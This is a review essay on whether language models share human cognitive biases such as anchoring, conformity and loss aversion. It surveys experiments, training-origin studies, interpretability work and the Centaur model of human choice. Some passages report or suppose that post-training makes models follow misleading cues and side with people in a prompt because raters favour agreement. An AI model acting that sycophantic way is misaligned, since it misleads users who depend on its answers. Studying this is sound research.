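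Users generally didn't pass their own bias on to the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect of a biased message compared with a neutral one was −0.020 when the user's bias matched the one tested and −0.026 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other models gave similar results. Loss aversion may be a partial exception, because in several models a loss-averse message raised it more than messages showing other biases did. The earlier messages hardly affected anchoring, and biased messages tended to reduce the bandwagon effect.

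These differences are hard to interpret because the scores don't reflect direction, so an earlier message could raise a score just by making a model's answers more erratic. The paper also describes the score in two ways, as a ratio based on two numerical answers in the main text and as a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 for a choice between three options in an appendix. It isn't clear how large a change in behaviour a difference of 0.03 represents.

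### Beliefs and preferences

Averaging over many biases can hide opposite trends. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, therefore separated ten questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, from six about preferences, such as choosing between bets. They put each question 100 times to 12 models from 2022 to 2024 and classified every answer as rational, human-like or neither. The models included a large one, a smaller one and an older one from each of four developers.

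Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but fewer to questions about preferences. The share of rational answers was 41 percentage points higher in newer models than in older ones for belief questions, but 23 points lower for preference questions. In large models, the share was 24 points higher than in smaller models of the same generation for belief questions and 33 points lower for preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions rationally, but most of its answers to five of the six preference questions were human-like.

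The comparison by size is rough. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but they don't give its size, and GPT-4o scores slightly higher than GPT-4 on a standard knowledge test.

The trend is also much less clear for anchoring and loss aversion, which had only one question each. The anchoring question came from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper and counted as a belief question. The loss-aversion question was the coin flip to win $110 or lose $100, and accepting it counted as rational. The table shows how often the four large models gave the rational answer.

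| Model | Anchoring | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 100% |

Only Gemini clearly fits the general pattern, and Llama shows the reverse. Asking a model one question 100 times measures its answer to that question precisely but provides little evidence about the bias in general.

Bini and colleagues didn't include a question about the bandwagon effect, and it isn't obvious whether one would belong with the questions about beliefs or those about preferences. Following others can reflect a belief that they may be right or a preference for being accepted.

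They also tried to correct the biases. Telling models to think as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 on questions about beliefs. For three questions based on prospect theory, they then added a summary of the theory and told the models to avoid the mistakes it describes. This made the share of rational answers 29 percentage points lower than with the simpler instruction. Describing a bias to a model may make the biased answer more likely, even when the prompt warns against it.

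If Kraishan's signs are right, his result for loss aversion contradicts the trend in preferences, since his generally newer models leaned away from the human pattern. The experiments with mixed gambles had a similar result, with most of the recent models weighing gains and losses almost equally. Bini's 12 models all predate the spread of reasoning models, so training in reasoning could have reversed the trend. The difference could also come from the bets. A model that refuses Bini's coin flip gets nothing, while one that refuses Malberg's gets a guaranteed gain, which makes refusal more attractive even without loss aversion. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give both generations of models the same bets.

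The anchoring results are easier to reconcile. Bini's question has a correct answer that a model may have learned, and anchors affect models less when they have. In Malberg's items, which Kraishan reused, the model chooses how much of a budget to allocate, which is arguably a matter of preference. Newer models could therefore anchor on these items even as their beliefs become more rational.

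## How the biases could pass from people to models

Language models learn from text that people wrote and from answers that people preferred, and they could pick up human biases from either. They could also make similar errors for reasons that have nothing to do with people.

### Four possible routes

A model could learn biased behaviour from ordinary text. In stories and news reports, for example, a house with a high asking price usually sells for more than a similar house with a low one. A model that learns to predict such text will tend to write a high sale price after a high asking price, and it might do the same after an irrelevant number. If anchoring arises this way, base models should already show it, and training on different text should change it.

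The training text also includes textbooks and papers about the biases, and a model could imitate the behavior they describe. To test this, researchers could train the same model with and without these texts and see whether it is less biased without them.

Models could also pick up the biases in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the reward model learns any bias in people's choices, and the language model may then reproduce or amplify it. For instance, people who hate losing money might prefer the more cautious of two pieces of investment advice. A bias that grows during post-training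 and changes with the raters' preferences would be evidence for this route.

A reward model's bias could come partly from earlier training, because developers often build the reward model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built from Llama and Gemma, which began with different leanings towards words about agency (roughly, getting ahead) and communion (getting along). Training on more human preferences reduced the difference.

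Finally, similar errors could come from the way a model processes text. Every word in the prompt can enter the calculation, so an irrelevant number might affect the answer simply by being there. The best evidence for this would be anchoring in a model trained only on artificial data in which irrelevant numbers never helped predict anything.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) attributes models' cognitive biases to training text, post-training and architecture. However, the architectural biases it describes concern the order of information, not anchoring, the bandwagon effect or loss aversion.

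### Copying the people in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how readily models copy human behaviour when a prompt describes it. They ran GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B 100 times each in every condition.

Study 1 used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which the prompt described as equal in value. In one version, the prompt added that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas and gave three similar examples. The model then chose between a guaranteed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. When the guaranteed sum was 10, the model followed people's preference in 37.5% of the runs, taking the sum in the favoured currency but not in the other. When the sum was only 5, the model still did this in 17% of the runs.

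Following the preference loses nothing when the sum is 10, and may even be sensible, since someone might give 12 Tanas for 11 Tenits. But at that rate 5 Tenits are worth fewer than 6 Tanas, so choosing the Tenits over the lottery is a clear mistake.

In Study 2, the models were told that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would also take the 12, so this preference doesn't show that people like Tenits better. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as in Study 1, and GPT-4o inferred a general preference for Tenits in every run.

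Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying without understanding. However, the prompt introduced the examples by saying that people "tend to treat them differently". A person who read that and then saw four cases of people choosing Tenits might well assume the writer meant to illustrate a preference for Tenits. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would make the same inference.

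Study 3 was about loss aversion. The prompt described an invented experiment in which people could accept or refuse coin flips to win $6 or lose between $2 and $7. It described either 43 or 10,583 participants, who were either loss-averse or gain-seeking (the opposite). The models then faced the same bets. The table shows their average loss-aversion coefficient, λ.

| People in the prompt | GPT-4o, 43 people | GPT-4o, 10,583 people | Qwen, 43 people | Qwen, 10,583 people |
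|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Qwen seems to have copied the majority bet by bet. By Yechiam and Tarabeih's method, a model that accepts a possible loss of $3 but refuses one of $4 has a λ of 1.75, and one that accepts $6 but refuses $7 has a λ of 0.93. Most people in the two invented groups began to refuse at these same amounts, $4 and $7.

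The models followed the reported behaviour of 43 people as readily as that of 10,583, which Yechiam and Tarabeih regard as a failure of statistical reasoning. For some of the bets the failure is mild, because if 75% of 43 people refuse a bet, that is more than three standard errors above half and already good evidence that most people would refuse. It is stranger that the models followed either group, since other people's dislike of a bet doesn't change its expected value. In a follow-up, GPT-4o decided on all the bets at once, and the reported behaviour then affected its choice only on the bet with equal gain and loss.

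Study 4 replaced the invented experiment with the published meta-analyses of human loss aversion. With no text, GPT-4o's λ was 1.09. It was 1.79 after the model received the abstract by Brown and colleagues, who report a λ of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after it received Yechiam and Zeif's abstract, which reports 1.07. Qwen's λ differed much less between the two abstracts, at 1.17 after Brown's and 1.05 after Yechiam and Zeif's. When GPT-4o received the full papers, its λ was 1.52 after Brown's and 1.08 after Yechiam and Zeif's.

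Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about a bias can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" in language models. In Study 4, however, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information in the text. An abstract about how people bet contains little besides what people do, so following the instruction arguably meant copying them. The condition with no text also left out this instruction, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the instruction. A fairer test would include the abstract but ask the model to win as much money as possible.

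Reading a paper in a prompt is also different from learning from it in training. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many descriptions of loss aversion with a λ of about 2, yet its own λ was only 1.09 when the prompt didn't mention loss aversion. If anything, this suggests that training on such descriptions does not make GPT-4o loss-averse in ordinary use, at least when the stakes are a few dollars.

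Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may copy less. Yechiam also co-wrote the meta-analysis that estimated λ at 1.07, so he has a stake in the wider dispute about loss aversion, though he and Tarabeih have made their data public.

### Before and after post-training

Researchers can find out what post-training adds by comparing a base model with its post-trained version. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) did this for three other biases, including the certainty effect and belief bias. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure things. For example, many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but when both probabilities are multiplied by four, they prefer the certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias includes accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. The scores measure how much more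 often a model gave the typical human answer in the treatment condition than in the control.

| Model | Training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| T5 | Base | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.39 |
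| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Results for the third bias, the decoy effect (in which adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between the others), were more mixed.

Post-training might have created these biases, or it might only have made them visible. A base model that can't follow the question format will answer about the same way in both conditions and score about 0. When Itzhak and colleagues gave the base version of Mistral some unrelated examples of the format, its score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the post-trained version's score without examples. The other base models still had low scores, so trouble with the format can't be the whole explanation.

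Post-training can't be the only source of anchoring or conformity, because Owusu and Feldman found anchoring in base models and Zhu and colleagues found conformity in them. However, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models from one family almost never followed misleading cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer. Post-training made the associated internal pattern three to five times stronger.

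*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks a model's overall proportion of bias through training. It was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after training on preferences, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The last increase is hard to attribute to human raters, because that stage rewards answers that pass a check rather than ones that people like.

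### Swapping the instruction data

If two models differ in both pretraining and instruction data, comparing them can't show which kind of training data caused a difference in bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two causes by training two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on different instruction data. They trained a version of each model on each of two collections of instructions with example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. Two of the four combinations matched the developers' original pairings, OLMo with Tulu-2 and T5 with Flan.

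The two models trained on Tulu-2 should resemble each other if a bias comes from the instruction data, while the two versions of T5 should resemble each other if it comes from the base model. To see how much the scores varied by chance, the researchers also trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples.

Across 32 biases, models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when groups overlap heavily. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data, so even the base-model groups were far from distinct. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

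The averages for anchoring, the bandwagon effect and loss aversion don't all follow this pattern.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Anchoring was stronger in T5 with either Flan or Tulu-2 as the instruction data, so it seems to depend on the base model. Loss aversion seems to depend on the instruction data, since all six runs with Tulu-2 scored higher than all six with Flan. The bandwagon effect shows no clear pattern.

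The result for loss aversion is not robust. The original OLMo model, which its developers also trained on Tulu-2 but with a more thorough method, scored −0.02. The test items come from Malberg's benchmark, where a preference for guaranteed gains can be mistaken for loss aversion. The evidence for anchoring is stronger, as the original T5 model scored 0.33 and the original OLMo model scored 0.06.

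Even a clear effect of the base model wouldn't show that the bias came from human text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data, and the swap doesn't separate these differences. The swap also didn't involve human feedback, so it can't show what raters' preferences contribute to the bias.

### What happens inside the model

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each computing new activations from those of the previous layer. Researchers can change some of these activations and see how the answer changes.

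In activation patching, researchers run the model on two versions of a prompt and save the activations from the first run. They then repeat the second run with a few of the saved activations copied into it. If copying the activations for one word in one layer brings back the first run's answer, those activations carried information that mattered to that answer.

Huang and colleagues, who built the SynAnchors benchmark, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B with ten questions where the model showed anchoring. Activations at the anchor and related words such as "higher" affected the answer only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. The researchers conclude that anchoring is a shallow effect that happens while the model is still combining words into basic meanings. But information moves between words as it passes through the layers, so later words may already carry the anchor's influence by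 the middle of the model. Patching the anchor would then have little effect.

Circuit localisation is a search for the connections in a model that carry an effect. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions, each after a sentence about the number on a slot machine. The control replaced the number with a string of Xs. The researchers subtracted the model's internal score for the anchor from its score for the correct answer. Anchoring reduces this difference.

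They then ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated contribution to this change. To test a set of top-ranked connections, they kept those as they were in the control run and gave everything else its values from the anchored run:

share recovered = (lead with the set kept − lead with anchor) / (lead in control − lead with anchor)

If the anchor lowers the lead from 5 in the control to 3, and the lead is 4.8 with the set kept, the set recovers 1.8 of the 2 lost, or 90%. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the change in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B but only 41% in the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B.

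Low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their top connections, and the connections found for one worked almost as well for the other. Post-training made more difference than whether the anchor was low or high. When the researchers tested the base version of Qwen with the connections that ranked highest in its post-trained version, the share recovered for low anchors fell from 92% to 29%. The pathways were concentrated in earlier layers in Llama but in middle and later layers in Qwen, so Huang's finding of a shallow effect in Llama may not apply to other models.

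These results fit the view that anchoring is present after pretraining and that post-training alters it, but they don't show why the pathways exist. A model also has to carry useful numbers from a prompt to its answer, and may use many of the same connections for that.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations or subtracting one, as Tak and colleagues did with fear. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, looked for such patterns for four groups of biases, one of which includes anchoring. They first trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell whether a prompt contained a bias trigger or a warning against bias. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time, but only because it detected the warning.

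They then added guidance to both prompts, recommending a rule of thumb in one and cautioning against it in the other. The classifier was still right 97.8% of the time, but it could still have been detecting the guidance, which was worded differently in each prompt. Reading information from activations also doesn't show that the information affects the answer, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses, so steering is a stronger test.

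Subtracting the difference between the two sets of activations reduced the bias score by 26–32% in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. But subtracting random patterns also reduced it, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. Patterns for one group of biases worked about as well on the others. In Qwen, steering against the group that includes anchoring lowered scores on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points. Much of the reduction may therefore come from disturbing the model, so it is weak evidence that *CogBias* found the source of any particular bias.

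Loss aversion has been studied less in this way. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derives patterns from Gemma-2-9B's choices between gambles and uses them to try to make the model more or less willing to take risks. This method doesn't separate loss aversion from ordinary risk aversion.

### Does reading in order make anchoring unavoidable?

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue that models would show anchoring even without any human bias to copy. Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism that lets a model use other words when it processes each word. In most language models, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words, a restriction called causal masking. Earlier words can therefore influence more of the model's calculations than later words can.

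The proofs assume that attention weights are never negative and at least one between different words is positive; that causal masking applies; and that the output depends on both the words and their positions. These assumptions are reasonable for standard models such as Llama, though T5 reads its input without causal masking.

Wu and colleagues' conclusions don't follow from their premises. They first claim that an earlier word always receives more total attention than a later one. This is true if each word spreads its attention evenly, but models don't have to do that. Suppose that in a three-word prompt, each of the first two words attends only to itself and the third attends only to the second. Every premise still holds, but the second word receives twice as much attention as the first.

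Wu and colleagues argue that an anchor must affect a model's answer because some information about the anchor reaches the model's activations at the question. But later layers can discard that information, just as a person can hear a number and not use it. Their argument also applies to any effect on the answer, including a shift away from the anchor, although they define anchoring as a shift towards it.

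They estimate that the answer must carry at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor, enough to tell about 25 equally likely anchors apart. In an experiment with only a high and a low anchor, each equally likely, the answer can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is less than a quarter of the supposed minimum.

Wu and colleagues also tested 12 models, none newer than 2024, and found stronger anchoring when the anchor came earlier in the text. This is evidence that position affects anchoring, but it doesn't show that anchoring is unavoidable, because gpt-oss-120b also processes text in order and showed little anchoring on general-knowledge questions.

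In an experiment with 289 people, anchors had more influence when they came before the background information than after it. Wu and colleagues predicted an effect size of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations and reported 0.52. But the averages and standard deviations they give imply about 0.79, which is above the predicted range.

They also prove that removing order effects exactly, by averaging a model's answers over every order of the input, takes an impractical number of runs, since even ten items have more than 3.6 million orders. Averaging wouldn't remove anchoring, because the anchor would still be in every prompt.

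There is no general reason for causal masking to make a model weigh losses more than gains. But if earlier information has more influence, a model could look loss-averse when a bet mentions the loss first. Yechiam and Tarabeih's bets all mentioned the loss first, so repeating them with the gain first would be a simple way to check this.

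## When the same error is not the same bias

The claim that a language model has a human bias can mean that the model gives the same pattern of answers as people, that the pattern responds to the same conditions, or that it has the same cause. The first can be true without the other two. Two clocks, for example, can both lose five minutes a day, one because its battery is weak and the other because its pendulum is too long. A new battery would help only the first clock.

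| Bias | Same pattern of answers? | Same conditions? | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Often: most models' answers shift towards the anchor | Partly: confidence and random anchors weaken it, as in people | Unknown: psychologists still disagree about the human cause |
| Bandwagon effect | Often, though recent model judges hardly react | Partly: uncertainty, a dissenter and a public vote matter, but a group often isn't necessary | Doubtful: most of the effect in small models needs no speaker |
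| Loss aversion | Mostly not for small bets: λ was close to 1 in most recent models | Little evidence: one model's λ rose when it saw all the bets in a list | No evidence |

Tang and Kejriwal (2024) review a wider range of decision-making biases and also find that models show some human biases but not others.

Even a complete match between human and model errors would be weak evidence of a shared cause, because models learn to predict text that people wrote. A system that does this well will reproduce many human errors, however it works inside. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an online essay, describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a language model of the usual design on their own internet. The model would write like an alien, but it might work more like a model trained on human text than like an alien mind.

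Some people also reason from models to people. *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-4 commits the gambler's fallacy and other classic errors even though it works with probabilities. The same errors in people would then be weaker evidence that people don't reason with probabilities. But GPT-4's probabilities are about the next word. A model can accurately predict that a gambler will call tails "due" after five heads, and write that, without working out the chance of tails.

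### Do the human explanations carry over?

In Lieder's model of anchoring, people stop adjusting early because further thought takes time. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model that answers directly. Such a model can't stop early, because it runs every word through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard, and it gains nothing by finishing sooner.

A defender of the explanation could reply that limited computation is enough. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces a number, and training favours whatever use of those layers predicts text best. If starting from a number in the prompt and correcting it slightly usually works well, training could build that shortcut into the model without the model ever choosing to save computation.

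If this is right, extra computation should weaken anchoring, but the evidence so far offers little support. Longer written reasoning made no reliable difference in Kraishan's small test. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) likened ChatGPT's written steps to the notes people make on a notepad. The ChatGPT models mostly avoided the traps in trick questions, and they stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented them from writing steps. Their advantage over earlier models therefore didn't depend on extra computation while answering.

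Normative influence depends on a wish for acceptance, and we have no good evidence that language models have one. But post-training could produce similar behavior. If human raters like agreement, a model could learn to side with the people in a prompt, especially when the prompt mentions an evaluation. This habit would come from past approval and would not require a wish for acceptance.

Such a habit could explain the effect of public votes in the experiment by Bito and colleagues, but the model could also be predicting what a person would do. Researchers could test this by giving the public and secret ballots to a base model and its post-trained version. If the base model's votes differed just as much between the two ballots, approval in post-training couldn't be the cause.

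Bito and colleagues also recorded Llama-3.1-70B's activations just before it voted, and subtracted those for a secret ballot from those for a public one. They did the same for prompts with and without the statement that the others had seen the room, then compared the directions of the two differences at each layer. They suggest that normative and informational conformity may have distinct internal mechanisms. However, the first pair of prompts differs in its voting rules and the second in what it says about wall colour and lighting. This difference in subject would itself affect the activations. A useful control would compare two differently worded statements about the voting rules.

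Loss aversion presupposes something to lose, and although a model has no savings, training can make some errors count more than others. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −2 for a wrong answer. Answering only when it is more than two-thirds sure looks like loss aversion with a λ of 2, but it maximises the model's expected score. It also gives us no particular reason to expect the same caution about coin flips for dollars.

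A model's own explanation can't settle whether it shares a human bias. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had models play a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they request, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. GPT-4 explained that it chose 19 because it was loss-averse. In another version of the game, every request below 20 carries the same fixed cost, so going lower than 19 gives up nothing extra. GPT-4 still didn't go lower, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation. People's answers didn't change significantly in that version either, so GPT-4's choices resembled people's even though its explanation of them failed. The game also doesn't measure λ, since every player ends up with a gain.

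### One pull or two?

Anchoring and the bandwagon effect are clearly distinct in people. Asch's participants worried about looking foolish in front of the group, but an anchor such as a number from a wheel of fortune causes no such worry. In language models, the two effects could be the same pull towards any content in the prompt, whether it is the number on a slot machine or an answer from six strangers. This is only a hypothesis, but several experiments are relevant to it.

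Models do have a tendency of this kind, called contextual entrainment. Niu and colleagues reported in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave higher probabilities to words that had already appeared in the prompt, even random ones. Liu and Chu found the same for whole sentences in a study of 26 models, *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026). If the prompt says "Paris is part of France" and then asks which country Tokyo is in, the model becomes more likely to reply with the sentence about Paris. Putting the false sentence "Tokyo is part of France" in the prompt has a similar effect. They traced entrainment to a small share of the attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between words. Switching off 2–4% of the heads largely removed the effect without hurting the model's performance.

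The experiments by Hu and Qu also fit the hypothesis, since most of the conformity they measured occurred without a speaker. When they hid the list of options, the two models they tested this way still dropped 75.4% of their correct answers after the bare assertions.

Other results count against a single shared cause. If the models were merely repeating the prompt's content, it shouldn't matter where that content came from, but Hu and Qu's models changed far fewer answers when the prompt described the lines as a random string. The trends with model size also conflict. Entrainment weakened as models grew, and larger models were generally less anchored in the SynAnchors tests, but the larger Qwen models in Hu and Qu's experiment were more likely to conform. The Qwen trend comes from only three small models, so it may not continue at larger sizes. Across the 20 models in Malberg's benchmark,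 anchoring and bandwagon scores were only weakly correlated, though a shared cause should make them rise and fall together.

The most direct test would be to switch off the attention heads that Liu and Chu identified and measure both biases again. If one mechanism causes both, they should shrink by similar proportions. An easier test would present the same number in different ways. A model could estimate Gandhi's age at death after reading that a slot machine stopped on 79, after reading that six people answered 79, or after seeing 79 alone on a line. If the source made no difference even when the prompt stressed that the six people were experts, the hypothesis would look much stronger.

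The shape of the shift would also help distinguish copying from treating 79 as a clue or adjusting from it. Copying should mainly raise the probability of 79 itself, while the other two should also raise the probability of 77 or 78.

### Problems of measurement

Gao and colleagues ran each of eight models 1,000 times and compared the answers with those of 108 people. A thousand runs of GPT-4 are more like one person answering the same question a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, than like a thousand participants. Some models gave the same answer in more than 98% of their runs. Gao and colleagues also gave models the demographic profiles of 143 real Americans, but this didn't make the answers more varied or more human-like.

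Repetition can't make up for a shortage of questions either. Suppose the size of a bias varies between questions with a standard deviation of σ_q, and repeated measurements on one question vary with a standard deviation of σ_r. For Q questions with R runs each, the standard error of the average bias is

√(σ_q²/Q + σ_r²/(Q × R))

If the standard deviation is 10 points both between questions and between runs of the same question, five questions with 1,000 runs each give a standard error of about 4.5 points. A hundred questions with ten runs each give about 1.05 points, with a fifth as many runs in total. Adding runs reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding questions also reduces the error from variation between questions.

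Gao and colleagues checked whether models remembered the experiments from training by asking them to reproduce the instructions for the shekel game and for the beauty contest, a much better-known game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. The models were right 75–100% of the time for the beauty contest and almost never for the shekel game. In earlier studies of the beauty contest, models reasoned at least as many steps ahead as people. In the shekel game, most models requested 19 or 20, while the typical human answer is 17, which takes two or three more steps of reasoning about the other player. Memory could plausibly explain the difference, though the games also differ in other ways.

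Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, raise the same concern about the early tests of GPT-3. They note that Binz and Schulz, who ran those tests, acknowledged that the human-like answers might come from text in the model's training set.

A model that stands in for people should respond to changes in wording as people do. Models sometimes respond to changes that shouldn't matter. GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in the shekel game in Chinese than in English, though the rules are the same in every language. Models can also respond differently from people to changes that should matter. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to wording that greatly changed its meaning, and found notable differences between people's responses and models'. Gao and colleagues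 recommend checking for both problems.

Even a stable score may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. The assumption that it does is called measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that psychologists examine this assumption thoroughly before using a test from one group of people on another. The same question arises for tests of bias. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), citing Löhn and colleagues among others, warns that many psychological tasks rest on implicit assumptions that don't transfer cleanly to machines. A question about a coin flip for $110, for instance, assumes that the respondent wants $110. *The Personality Illusion* recommends combining such tests with studies of what happens inside the model.

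### Can a model stand in for people?

If models shared people's biases closely enough, researchers could try out an experiment on a model before paying people to take part. Gao and colleagues advise caution, having tried several ways of making models play the shekel game as people do. Models given sample answers mostly copied them. Access to the original paper on the game brought GPT-4's answers closer to people's, but they still differed significantly. Only GPT-4o produced a similar distribution, and only after extra training on the human answers it was supposed to reproduce. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better or fail differently.

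The most ambitious attempt at a stand-in is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The extra training scored Centaur only on how well it predicted those choices, so it learned what people do rather than what they should do.

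Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had kept out of training. The score was the average of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models, including one based on prospect theory. Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.44, or about 64%, for the person's choice, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

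Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that weren't in its training data. One was a familiar task about spaceships with a new story about magic carpets. Centaur scored 0.51 on it, and a specialised model scored 0.61. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play a learning task by itself, its runs reproduced the range of strategies different people use, instead of all resembling an average person.

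These results are good evidence that a language model can learn human patterns of choice and apply them in some new conditions. Because Centaur was trained on millions of human choices, the results don't show that ordinary models already have human biases. Centaur also didn't fully match people when Gao and colleagues tried it on the shekel game. Its answers varied as people's do, but in different proportions.

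Some critics suspect that Centaur predicts choices without relying much on the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that Centaur beat the specialised models even when the prompt contained no task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the participants' earlier choices. Earlier choices can make prediction much easier. If someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing else about them can score −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2), or 0.50, where lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69.

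Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed the order would have predicted people's real choices very badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the specialised models did. On two of the tasks it did so even when the prompt contained only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

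The order to answer J is an odd test of a model like Centaur, though, because the rest of the prompt described a participant who was plainly not following it, and Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict participants, not to obey orders. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. The prompts that contained only earlier choices are stronger evidence for the critics.

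Other critics argue that even perfect predictions wouldn't explain human behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* welcomes Psych-101 as a resource but objects that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human minds. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies the objection to the learning task, where some people plan ahead and others just repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur reproduces this mixture but has no explicit mechanism for planning.

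*Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it could probably model any data with some statistical regularity. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted people's answers in a set of economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's answers with only 35%. This shows that Centaur had learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a model trained the same way on data from artificial players might have predicted their answers as well.

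Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a theory of the mind as the next step, and they argue that its predictions can help researchers find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1 generated the rule that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. To find where this rule failed, Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. People had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority of ratings. A revised rule that gave weight to both the count and the experts' reliability fitted the data about as well as Centaur, and it provides the explanation of how people chose.

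### Auditing without a shared psychology

A school that uses a model to mark essays needs to know whether an earlier mark in the prompt lowers the new one, but not whether the model anchors for the same reason as a teacher. *Machine Psychology* (2023) argues that models need thorough behavioural testing because so many people rely on them and their behaviour is increasingly complex. Such tests don't require assuming that models and people share a psychology. Hu and Qu, for example, use "conformity" only as a name for measurable changes in a model's answers.

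An audit of this kind avoids some of the problems with comparisons with people. The control prompt shows what the model would have answered without the earlier mark, so the school needs no human participants. Repeated runs of one model also suit the school's purpose, because that model will mark the essays. The school still needs many different essays, which should resemble the ones its students write.

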